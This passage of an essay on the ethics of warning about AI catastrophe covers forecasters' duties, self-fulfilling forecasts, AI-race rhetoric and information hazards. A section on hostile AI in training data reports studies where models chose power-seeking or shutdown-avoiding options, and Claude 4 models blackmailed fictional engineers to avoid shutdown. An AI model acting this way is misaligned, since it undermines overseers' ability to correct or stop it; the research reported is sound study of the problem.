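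Forlini thinks that Coxon is more likely to create anxiety than change. Her evidence is mainly her friends' reaction, but the worry is sensible. Frightened readers need something to do, although the suggestion doesn't have to come from the person who frightened them. After Coxon's posts, other people urged the public to call their legislators. Coxon could have added that himself in a sentence. His mistake was to address his main request to AI researchers while giving interviews meant for everyone else, so the request didn't apply to most of the people he alarmed.

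A warning without a remedy also gives an opportunity to anyone who already has one. Sanders quickly responded to Coxon with a pause bill, but according to paddo he was already drafting it. The bill might be a good one, and Coxon suggested something similar, a temporary ban. But the example shows that saying nothing about remedies doesn't keep the discussion open for long, because other people will attach their own proposals to the warning, including some that the predictor may know to be useless.

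She may also know best where to intervene. Unlike a senator, somebody who has trained large models can say when a company could stop a training run to test the model, and which tests the staff skip when they are in a hurry. These details fall well short of a policy, but the people who write policies need them, and providing them takes the researcher much less effort than writing a treaty would.

These arguments support a duty to say what you know about how the harm might be prevented, and to admit it if you know nothing. Anyone who gives a warning can do this, and it keeps listeners from mistaking them for a fatalist. The arguments don't establish that everyone who predicts harm must work out a solution, but a predictor owes more if they have the right skills, helped to cause the danger or have the power to act.

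By this standard, Coxon did fairly well. He gave a warning at some personal sacrifice and stopped contributing. He had worked on pretraining, not on safety or policy, so nobody should have expected a draft law from him. Forlini's demand for evidence was fairer than her demand for a remedy, since he could have given at least one example of a company cutting corners. He could also have said what conditions a training run should meet.

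### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

People who think their work is dangerous often keep doing it because they expect that someone else would do it if they quit. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with small children, who is offered a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone more eager who will push the research along faster. If only the consequences matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this answer left out George's integrity, because it treated his deepest commitments as just more preferences to weigh against everyone else's.

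The argument has a factual weakness as well, because companies don't fully replace everyone who leaves. When a researcher quits, her employer has to offer slightly more money to attract another, and at the higher price companies hire slightly fewer people. The number of researchers therefore falls by

d / (s + d)

Here s is the percentage by which the supply of researchers grows when pay rises by 1 percent, and d is the percentage by which companies' demand for them shrinks. If both are 1, each departure leaves the industry half a researcher short. If hardly anyone else has the skill, s is close to 0 and each departure leaves the industry nearly a whole researcher short. If many qualified people want the job, s is large and the loss is close to zero. So the excuse is least convincing from the rare experts whom companies pay the most to keep.

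George could also do some good by working slowly. An AI researcher whose job is to make models more capable cannot do good this way if she does her job well, since a worried researcher who trains a better model speeds up the race as much as a cheerful one. A safety researcher is in a different position because, if she left, her company might replace her with somebody less critical, or with nobody.

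Some philosophers would hold George responsible even if his refusal made no difference. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), discusses the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew had a noticeable effect. He argues that each airman is accountable for what they did together, because each intentionally took part. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks being replaceable makes them innocent, but it is less useful to someone who accepts her share of the blame and wants to know whether staying or leaving would save more people.

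Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, addresses people in this position in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He admits that for years he played down the danger because he wanted to carry on with work he loved. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks the companies' safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also quotes Coxon, who said his former colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

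Bengio rejects the argument that a responsible company or country must win the AI race, on the grounds that none is prepared to build AI safely. This doesn't quite answer the argument, because if every company is unprepared but one is half as likely as the others to cause a disaster, it still matters which one wins. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and he tells readers in his letter that the organization lacks "time, and people like you". On the other hand, this means he offers them something to do after they resign, which Coxon did not.

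A few weeks later, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued against calls of this kind. He named the position SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises his case. Alexander would most like to see a global pause, but he doubts that it will happen. If it doesn't, people's best hope may be that the companies most worried about safety are ahead and can spend their lead on making AI safe. Persuading those companies to stop, or their most worried employees to resign, would throw that hope away. The economist Nicholas Decker agrees. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), Decker argues that precautions are expensive and that only a company with a lead can afford them, so if the leaders paused, riskier companies would catch up. (Mechanize, the automation company, sponsored the post, though Decker says that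 his views are independent.)

Whether this is right depends on how the other companies would respond. Suppose a careful company has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first, and a careless one has a 20 percent chance. If both race and are equally likely to win, the risk is

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15

If the careful company drops out and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 20 percent, as Alexander and Decker fear. But the careless company may slow down once its main rival has gone. If it spent more time on safety and reduced its own risk to 14 percent, everyone would be slightly better off without the careful company. Nobody knows how a real company would react, and most of the people who have to guess are paid by one of the companies involved.

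Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more general objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He recommends acting in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted the same way. Building dangerous AI first because "we are the good guys" fails this test, since the other side can adopt the same plan just as sincerely. If four companies each race because they consider themselves the most careful, at least three of them are wrong. Alexander, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), answers that he too wants a bargain first. He would prefer all governments and companies to agree on a pause and, failing that, the most safety-minded companies to agree on one among themselves.

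A company has more choices than racing or giving up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop trying to make its models more capable, move those staff to safety and products, and resume if no other company follows. It would lose only part of its lead. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, which companies are not used to doing. An individual can't easily copy this plan, because few people can leave a job for six months to see whether others do the same.

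Resigning may still influence others, but it is hard to predict how much. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with a similar message, got about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. In paddo's view, Coxon's reached more people because senior people still inside the companies said he was right. If so, his resignation had as much influence as it did partly because Hubinger and Marks had not resigned.

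Bengio's advice is therefore strongest for people with rare skills whose work makes models more capable, and weaker for those who test the models or who could confirm what a departing colleague says, provided they actually do so. Anyone who stays in order to have influence may reason as Bengio says he did, and believe whatever lets her keep her job. To guard against this, she should write down which decisions she expects to change and what would make her leave, then show the list to a friend outside the company.

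### The forecaster, the engineer and the official

| | Outside forecaster | Engineer building the system | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Yes, if she has found something new | Yes, inside the company first if there is time | Yes, if the public can't see the danger |
| Give evidence | All her data and reasoning | Whatever she can safely release, and the rest to a regulator or evaluator | Whatever only a government can obtain |
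| Propose a remedy | What she knows, or an admission that she has none | Changes to the parts she understands | A plan, or a process for making one |
| Stop contributing | Usually nothing to stop | Yes, if her work adds to the danger and few people could replace her | Stop funding or approving the work |

A forecaster who works from public data and has never built an AI system has the lightest duties. She can publish her conditional forecasts and leave the policy to others, as Robin Hanson did with his book on emulated minds. But if she tells millions of people on television that they may die, she should be ready for the question Forlini's friend asked.

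The engineer owes the most as a private person, because she has special knowledge and is helping to cause the harm. Many professional codes include rules for engineers whose managers overrule them on safety. The US National Society of Professional Engineers, for example, requires its members to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority if lives are in danger. Most AI researchers don't belong to such a body, and until recently they had no obvious authority to notify.

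Her chief executive owes even more, since he can change what the company does. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complains that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". An outsider who only warned of the danger would have done something useful, but an executive who gives the same warning and continues to build adds to the danger, and he can't plead that remedies are somebody else's job.

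An official may know less about the technology than any of them, but preventing such harms is part of her job. If she can't devise a remedy, she has to find people who can. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, asks Congress to do this by setting up a bipartisan commission with members from inside and outside government. One precedent, the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, took about twenty months to report. Five months later, Congress followed its recommendation to create a director of national intelligence. A similar commission on AI, set up at the end of 2026, might not lead to a law until 2029, which is very late if the people Coxon worked with are right about the end of the decade. Baird therefore wants Congress to take some steps at once, such as requiring independent reviewers inside the companies.

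## How publishing a prediction changes what happens

Unlike the published date of an eclipse, a published forecast about people may affect the outcome, because people may change what they do in response. This can make the forecast either more or less accurate.

The American sociologist Robert Merton described how belief in a prediction can make it less or more likely to come true. His 1936 example of a self-defeating prediction was Marx's claim that workers under capitalism would become ever poorer. Socialists who spread the prediction encouraged workers to organise, and their unions slowed the trend Marx expected. In 1948 Merton illustrated a self-fulfilling prediction with a story about a sound bank. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, depositors who believe it rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals cause the bank to fail.

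Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, argues that whether a forecast defeats or fulfils itself depends on how people respond to one another. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be crowded, so a forecast tends to defeat itself among them. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and among them a forecast tends to fulfil itself. A warning about a technology may reach both groups. Some officials may step in because they fear that nobody else will, while some companies may hurry because they expect their rivals to.

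### When a published forecast can still be right

A published forecast can be correct even if people change their behaviour in response to it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved this in 1954. As Palacio-Vera explains, they treated the outcome as a function of the published forecast and used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology. If the function is continuous and its values stay within fixed limits, at least one forecast will still be correct after people have reacted to it. Simon's example was an election poll that sways voters.

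Suppose a health agency announces the probability that a typical district will have a severe flu outbreak. The higher the number, the more people get vaccinated, so announcing a probability p makes the real probability

0.8 − 0.5p

If the agency announces 0.8, the real probability falls to 0.4 and the agency looks alarmist. We can find a forecast that stays correct by setting the announced probability equal to the resulting one. Then p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8 / 1.5, or about 0.53.

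Such a number must exist. The result is 0.8 if the agency announces 0 and 0.3 if it announces 1, so it starts above the announcement and ends below it. Because the result changes smoothly as the announcement rises, the two must be equal somewhere in between. Brouwer's theorem extends this reasoning to forecasts of many quantities at once.

Suppose a rating agency announces a probability p that a bank will fail, and the reaction of nervous depositors makes the real probability 0.2 + 0.7p. If the agency announces 0.2, the real probability becomes 0.34. The only forecast that stays correct is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. An accurate forecast can therefore do a lot of damage, since the bank would have only a 0.2 chance of failing if the agency announced 0.

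Sometimes no published number is correct. Suppose a transport office announces the probability that a bridge will jam, and drivers take another route only if the number is at least 0.5. If they do, the probability of a jam falls from 0.7 to 0.2. Any announcement below 0.5 is therefore too low, because the probability stays at 0.7, and any announcement of 0.5 or more is too high, because the probability falls to 0.2.

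| | Flu outbreak | Bank failure | Jam on the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of believing the forecast | Prevents harm | Feeds harm | Prevents harm, but only from 0.5 upwards |
| Result of announcing 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Result of announcing 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Result of announcing 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Forecast that stays correct | About 0.53 | About 0.67 | None |

The transport office can still publish two conditional forecasts, 0.7 if drivers keep using the bridge and 0.2 if they take another route. Both remain correct whatever the drivers decide.

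Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that she knows how people will react, including how much they will believe her. If only half as many people respond to the flu warnings, the formula becomes 0.8 − 0.25p, and the forecast that stays correct rises to 0.64. Palacio-Vera finds that she doesn't need this knowledge if there are enough hermits, because people correct their expectations after being wrong. If everyone is a tracker and trusts her completely, a forecast that would have been wrong in private can come true once she publishes it. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) is more pessimistic about markets, finding that even in a well-behaved economy a correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

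### Learning the response by trial and error

A forecaster who publishes repeatedly can try to learn how people respond. Computer scientists use the term performative prediction for problems where a prediction influences what it predicts. A navigation app, for example, alters the traffic it predicts, and the company then trains the next version on traffic that the last one influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. This is the same idea as a forecast that stays correct after publication.

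Suppose the health agency announces 0.8 in the first winter, and every later winter announces the share of districts that had an outbreak the winter before. Its forecasts will be 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55, eventually settling at about 0.53. Perdomo and colleagues work out when repeated retraining settles like this, which is roughly when people don't react too strongly to the forecast. In these examples, a change of 0.1 in the forecast must change the result by less than 0.1.

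The bridge fails this condition even if we make the drivers more realistic. Suppose drivers' thresholds for switching routes are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, so that more of them switch as the forecast rises. A correct forecast now exists, at about 0.49. But if the transport office announces 0.7 one month, most drivers avoid the bridge and the frequency of jams falls to 0.2. If it announces 0.2 the next month, they all come back and the frequency returns to 0.7. The forecasts could alternate like this forever. If the office instead moved its forecast only a quarter of the way towards each new result, it would get close to 0.49 within a few months. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a much more general result, that a learning method will reach stability if its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

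A forecast can be stable without being good. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce give no one a reason to change them, even if a different model would have done better. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that this difference in performance can be arbitrarily large.

For a warning, however, the most accurate forecast may be the worst one to publish. People often grade forecasts by the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. Lower scores are better. If the rating agency announces a 0.67 chance of failure, its average score is 0.22. If it announces that the bank will certainly fail, the bank fails 90 percent of the time and the agency's average score improves to 0.10. An agency paid only for accuracy would therefore do best to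 announce certain failure, even though the announcement would start a bank run.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proposes that a forecaster treat the probability of the outcome as fixed while choosing a forecast, then repeat the process with the probability that results. This removes the incentive to announce certain failure. But the rating agency would still end up at 0.67, so it might do better to show its analysis to the bank's managers before telling the depositors. The health agency is tempted to exaggerate for a different reason. If it announced that outbreaks were certain, only 30 percent of districts would have one, though after a few such winters people would probably stop believing it.

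### Judging a warning when the harm never came

When people act on a warning and no harm follows, it may be hard to tell whether they prevented the harm or were never in danger. The ozone layer is a fairly clear case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in fridges and spray cans, would damage the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone was disappearing over Antarctica every spring, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to limit the gases.

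Scientists could check each step of this story. The damage had started before governments acted. Research aircraft found high levels of a reactive form of chlorine where ozone was disappearing. After countries phased out the gases, their concentration in the air began to fall. In 2009 researchers led by a NASA scientist simulated a world without any limits on the gases, in which two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Nobody can check that result by observation, but the simulation relies on chemistry that people have measured.

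The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The fault was real, and in 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of his tills because they crashed when customers used cards that expired in 2000. In early 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them got wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

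However, Italy and several other countries prepared much less and also had few serious problems. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, though these countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that American companies had already fixed. The repairs probably prevented many expensive failures, but the predictions of long power cuts and food shortages were probably exaggerated. To be more certain, we would need to know what the engineers found, because a list of faults that would have stopped a power station is much better evidence than the size of the repair bill.

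People can judge a forecaster more fairly if she published conditional forecasts. Suppose she gave great harm a probability of 0.75 if the eleven AI companies don't all pause, and 0.25 if they do. If they pause and no harm follows, only the second forecast can be scored, and its Brier score is 0.06. A critic who scored the first forecast instead would wrongly give her 0.56. A single event is still very weak evidence of her skill. If she made forty forecasts of 0.25 and their conditions were all met, about ten of the harms should have happened.

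This method leaves a loophole. A forecaster who wants a pause can say that harm is 99 percent likely without one. If the companies believe her and pause, nobody will score that forecast. Anyone judging her should also ask her to predict early signs of the danger, such as the level of chlorine over Antarctica or the number of faults engineers will find in a test. They can also score her forecasts for places where nobody acted.

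### Talk of an AI race

A warning that a rival is about to build a dangerous technology can be self-fulfilling. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both an AI race and talk of one, such as giving developers a reason to cut corners on safety and making conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to cooperate.

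The game that Roussel and colleagues analysed, in which two states choose whether to race or pause, can show how a forecast might start a race. If the states are equally capable and both think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, each does what it expects the other to do, so both are trackers. We can calculate from the game's payoffs that a state should race once it thinks the chance of its rival racing is a little more than one in five. If an analyst convinces both states that the chance is 30 percent, both will race, and people may later think the analyst's estimate was too low. If both states thought a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a safe win would be good, the same forecast would have no effect, because they would pause anyway.

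Talk of a race has since become common in Washington. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, traces it to 2017, when China announced a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that his company could keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, and it came to see AI as a contest the United States had to win.

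Companies and investors have also used the race as an argument against safety rules. In 2024, when California considered a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models before releasing them, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, May 2026) described China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" in American arguments against slowing down.

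The Chinese government may not have been in the race that Americans described. According to Transformer, China's main national AI strategy never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, but they have invested far less than their American rivals. A critique in Lawfare adds that a race implies a finish line, which competition in AI doesn't have, and that other countries quickly copy what the leader learns.

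The clearest sign that American talk has affected China comes from a 2025 conference in Shanghai. The Trump administration had just published an AI plan whose first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were calling for safety rules. This evidence is a single remark reported by an American researcher, and the article is not independent support for the 2018 paper because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind it.

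Companies have reasons to race even if nobody talks about China. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in a large enough market race to build AGI even though they expect to lose by achieving it. Talk of a race has probably made restraint harder, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason companies are racing. Anyone who warns about a rival can at least report what the rival has done, and separately forecast what it would do if others offered to pause.

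### Text about hostile AI

Warnings about AI may also affect how AI behaves. Language models are pretrained on text, much of it from the internet, that includes novels about murderous machines and serious articles about the danger of AI. In 2025 Alex Turner suggested, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, that a model might learn from such text how people expect an AI to behave, and then behave that way. Misalignment here means that a model acts against the goals its developers intended.

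Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea as follows:

1. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Each trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI and of hostile machines.
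3. They gave a third model ordinary text plus millions of invented documents in which AIs choose harmful actions, making up about 1 percent of the total. A fourth got a similar amount of text about AIs that choose well.
4. They gave every model thousands of short scenarios, each with a good option and a harmful one. The harmful option would usually help an AI to get more power, avoid being shut down or pursue some other goal.

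The researchers wrote the invented documents to match some of the scenarios and held out the rest to test whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option.

| What the model learned from | Scenarios that the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
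| Web text plus harmful AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The filtering result is the most relevant to people who write warnings, because it concerns what people actually publish. Removing discussion of AI made the model noticeably better behaved. But the filter removed novels, news and technical papers together, so the experiment can't show how much the warnings contributed. The extra documents about harmful AIs had only a small effect, and none on the other scenarios.

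Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training to make them helpful and safe, and tested them again with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model first trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about harmful AIs now did better than the one trained without it. The team suggests that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on many examples of it. The models were far smaller than frontier AI, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The team also trained each model only once.

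In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about harmful ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies differed in the expected order, but by less. In ordinary conversations, the two trained on documents about AI did not differ consistently, and both did as well as or better than the third. When the models worked as agents, all three behaved about equally well on average. OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining. Adding them earlier, or adding more of them, might have had a more lasting effect.

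Anthropic has had more success with good examples. In tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the models were falling back on what they had learned in pretraining, probably from science fiction, because their safety training had not covered such situations. As evidence, they note that Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name. When they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. This is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but weaker evidence that stories caused the problem, since good examples might help whatever the cause.

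The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI escapes human control, and Tice and colleagues based one of their test questions on a passage from it. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* defends writing such scenarios. It describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which fake documents saying that Claude often cheats made Claude more likely to cheat, although ordinary further training removed most of the effect. The group also points out that a single scenario is a tiny fraction of all the text used in training, and that AI companies can leave such text out if the problem proves serious.

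Saying that each publication has little effect is a weak defence for a whole research community, which publishes a great deal. A much stronger defence is that a few companies can filter what their models read, or add a million stories about AIs that behave well, far more easily than everyone else can stop discussing the danger. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than filtering, and that it lowered average scores on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points. On present evidence, the effect on models gives companies a reason to choose their training data carefully, but it is a poor reason for anyone to keep quiet about AI risk.

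### Publishing, publishing in part and withholding

Some warnings are dangerous because they are correct. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone else to cause it. The definition covers much of what a person who foresees harm might want to say, but not false claims about a rival, which people can answer by publishing better evidence.

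Bostrom distinguishes several forms of this danger. In a data hazard, the harm comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough, because a skilled person can work out the rest. The possibility of a fission bomb was one example, and physicists disagreed about whether to keep their results secret. An attention hazard can come from facts that are already public. If experts keep discussing a country's greatest weakness, its enemies don't have to search for it.

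When a prediction poses a data hazard, the forecaster can usually publish part of it. She can report that an AI model gave useful help with making a virus, describe how she tested it and say how likely she thinks an attack is, but leave out the model's answers. The public gets the warning, and she can give the answers to the company that made the model and to a government laboratory. Similarly, researchers who find a software flaw often tell the developer first and everyone else a few months later.

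Suppose attackers have a 10 percent chance each year of finding a flaw on their own, and defenders need two years to fix it once they know about it. If the researcher publishes everything, attackers can use the flaw for the whole two years. If she tells nobody, the chance that an attacker finds it within ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. If she tells only the defenders, and none of them leaks it, the chance that an attacker finds it before the defenders fix it is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19 percent.

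An idea hazard is harder to handle, because any useful description may give the idea away. Complete silence makes sense if the idea would help attackers much more than defenders and other people are unlikely to think of it soon. But clumsy attempts at secrecy can draw attention to the idea. Bostrom notes that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An enemy who learns that someone is hiding an idea may also conclude that it is worth having. Once attackers have the idea, keeping it secret mainly hurts the people who could have prepared a defence.

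## Whether to announce a catastrophe as certain or as avoidable

Someone who publishes a warning must decide how certain to sound. Saying that a flood is coming might frighten people into preparing or convince them that preparing is pointless, but saying only that there may be a flood is easier to ignore. The philosophers Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy both wanted people to dwell on the disaster, and Dupuy went further, recommending that people treat it as part of a fixed future. Psychologists have since tested how tens of thousands of people respond to frightening messages, though few of those messages were about the end of the world.

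### Jonas and the worse forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas argued that the effects of modern technology had become too large and too distant for anyone to predict reliably. He recommended what he called a heuristics of fear. Because people often don't know how much they value something until they imagine losing it, he thought they had a duty to imagine the worst that a technology might eventually do, and to let the thought move them. When forecasts disagree, he wanted people to give more weight to the worse one, because he thought nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, even if they may gamble with their own savings.

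Suppose some experts put the chance of a new technology ending humanity at 1 percent and others put it at 20 percent. Jonas would want a government to act as though the second group could well be right. This is a rule for making decisions and doesn't make 20 percent the best estimate, so a scientist who agrees with Jonas should still report both figures.

The rule also gives clear guidance only when one option is much more dangerous than the other. A government might fear that advanced AI will kill everyone, and also fear that without advanced AI it could not stop an engineered pandemic from doing the same. The worst forecast for each choice is then that everyone dies, so the government has to go back to comparing probabilities.

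Jonas defended people whose warnings don't come true. Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, quotes his remark that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". If the prophecy succeeds, Jonas thought, it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists because things turned out better than they predicted. But some alarmists are simply wrong, and this defence only covers those whose warnings changed what people did.

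### Dupuy's fixed future

Dupuy thinks warnings fail because people can know about a disaster without believing in it. When he wrote, scientists had been warning about climate change for more than 25 years, with little result. He blames the usual picture of time as a tree, in which the present branches into many possible futures. Some branches avoid the disaster, so people assume they will end up on one of those, and the disaster never seems real to them.

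He illustrates the alternative with a story by the philosopher Günther Anders, in which Noah is tired of warning people who don't take him seriously. One day Noah puts on sackcloth and ashes, as if in mourning. A crowd gathers and asks who has died, and he tells them that they have. They ask when this happened, and he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to help him build an ark so that the prediction "may become false", and later a roofer joins them.

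Dupuy calls his alternative to the tree "projected time". *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a paper on Dupuy and another French philosopher, Gilles Deleuze, sets out how it is supposed to work. One of Dupuy's examples is the prophet Jonah, whom God orders to announce that the city of Nineveh will fall in forty days. Jonah runs away. On Dupuy's reading, he foresees that the people will repent, that God will spare them, and that he will look like a false prophet. All of this happens once he finally delivers the message. Dupuy wants Jonah's announcement to be true when he makes it and still to save the city. Applied to Nineveh, his account goes like this:

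1. Jonah chooses a moment after the disaster, say day 41. Dupuy treats this later moment as fixed, but leaves open exactly when the disaster happens.
2. Jonah describes the disaster as someone would look back on it from that moment. By day 41, he says, Nineveh will necessarily have fallen.
3. The people react to what he says about day 41, and their reaction helps to cause whatever happens by then. The present and the future therefore form a loop.
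4. Day 41 would be the same even if the people acted differently. Dupuy compares this to the story of Oedipus, who fulfils the prophecy about him despite everything he and his parents do to prevent it.
5. The people repent, and on day 41 the city is still standing. Dupuy says that the truth of a claim about what must happen depends on when somebody makes it. So "Nineveh will necessarily have fallen by day 41" was true on day 1 and is false on day 41.

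The last step is meant to prevent a contradiction, and in a narrow sense it does, because a sentence such as "It is raining" can be true at one time and false at another. But it is hard to say what was fixed. If the city's ruin on day 41 was fixed, the people could not have saved it, and they had no more reason to repent than a patient has to call a doctor who cannot help. If only the date was fixed, and the city could be either standing or in ruins, then two futures were open on day 1, and we are back to the tree. Letting the sentence change from true to false later doesn't help, because if the city is standing on day 41, anyone who said on day 1 that it had to fall by then was mistaken.

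The loop has a related problem. A published forecast stays correct only if people's reaction to it leads to the outcome it describes, so a forecast of certain ruin becomes false if it makes people save the city. Elsewhere Dupuy deals with this by leaving a small chance that the disaster will happen by accident, despite everyone's efforts. That is coherent, but it amounts to forecasting that the disaster is unlikely, which is very different from Noah's message.

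*Diabolical Diagramming* also describes a simplified version that is easier to defend, in which the disaster is certain but has no date, and people can only postpone it. Many people think of their own deaths this way and still look both ways before crossing the road. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent every year forever, a war would be certain eventually, and the chance of avoiding one for a century would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1 percent would raise that chance to about 90 percent. So people can gain a great deal by delaying a disaster that is certain in the long run. Dupuy does not accept this version as it stands, because he thinks that treating the disaster as certain could discourage people from trying to avoid it.

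The stories also support him less than he thinks, because the frightened people in both can see something they could do. In the Bible, Jonah attaches no condition to his prophecy, but the king of Nineveh tells his people to repent because God might change his mind. They act because they hope the disaster is avoidable. The carpenter who visits Noah already knows that an ark would help.

Critics have mostly attacked the politics of Dupuy's proposal. He thinks people need to share one picture of the coming disaster to coordinate on postponing it. *Diabolical Diagramming* objects that companies profiting from fossil fuels have no reason to join in, and retells Douglas Rushkoff's story of advising five wealthy men, one of whom was building an underground bunker. Anyone who notices how strong the opposition is may give up. The paper also reports Benoît Pelopidas's criticism that Dupuy never turns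 his ideas into a political programme, so readers may just hope for good luck. Drawing on Deleuze, the paper suggests that people facing powerful opponents will try harder if they think the outcome is still undecided, though it doesn't test this on anyone.

Dupuy says that a theory of time only has to be consistent and useful for the problem at hand, so it is fair to judge his advice by whether people act when told that a disaster is certain.

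### How people respond to frightening messages

The best-known theory of how people respond to warnings is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to Witte, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the danger seems trivial, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who answer yes to both try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. The others try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. If Witte is right, a warning needs an efficacy message, which tells people what they can do and that it works.

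The largest test of this and similar theories is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 248 samples with 27,372 participants in total. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would score higher about 58 percent of the time.

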